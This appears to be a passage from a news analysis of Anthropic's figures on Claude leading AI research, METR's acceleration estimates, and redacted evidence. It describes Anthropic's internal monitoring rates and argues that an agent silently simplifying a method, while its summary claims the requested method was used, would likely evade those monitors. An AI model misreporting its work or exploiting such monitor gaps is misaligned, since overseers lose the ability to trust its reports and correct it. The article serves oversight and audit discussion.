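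Anthropic published its own figures eleven days later in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

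The index tracks who does the work, not whether the work is correct. Anthropic compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. If an agent uses a simpler method and its summary presents that method as the one requested, the work could still count as AI-led. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

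Anthropic's oversight figures probably don't cover this problem either. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on its main internal platform. A monitor checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. Anthropic designed these systems to catch threats and worrying behaviour that builds up gradually. Leaving out a training stage is not dangerous in itself, so it would be unlikely to set off an alarm.

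### What METR found at Anthropic

The best independent evidence on whether agents speed up research comes from METR, whose researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026, and interviewed staff. Their main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that the overall acceleration on well-defined tasks is about 2 times, but could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

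This is evidence that shortcuts don't make agents useless for research. Anthropic's researchers mostly use agents as assistants, and they can eventually tell from a model's benchmark scores whether a change to its training helped, however the agent described that change. But METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The finding is therefore weak evidence about research that doesn't produce such a score, including much of the work on whether a model is safe.

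Staff estimates were much higher. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. METR had objected to similar evidence in May, when its review (METR, 2026) of Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. People's reports of their own productivity can be misleading, as can an agent's report of its own replication.

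The public can't check METR's estimate in detail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. He promises the company's own analysis in the coming weeks.

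The estimates matter because Anthropic uses its assessment of automated research to decide when its models need more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration.

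Outside researchers still depend on what AI companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary, and judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring automated AI research. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Those evaluators could randomly sample experiments that agents led, compare the code with the request and the agent's report, and rerun the baselines. This would measure how often agents simplify methods in real research, which can't be determined from usage figures or benchmark scores.
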